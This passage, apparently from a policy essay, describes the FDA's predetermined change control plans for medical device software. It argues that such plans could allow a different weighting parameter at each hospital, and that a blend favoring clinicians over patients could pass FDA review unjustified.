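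The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for medical devices that comes closer to a permitted range. Since December 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a "predetermined change control plan" with a device under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes can differ between clinical sites, so a plan could in principle allow a different λ at each hospital.

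The plan is still the manufacturer's, however, and it covers only software that counts as a medical device. The FDA assesses whether the device would stay safe and effective. A blend that was equally safe but suited clinicians better than patients could pass that test without anyone having to justify favoring clinicians.
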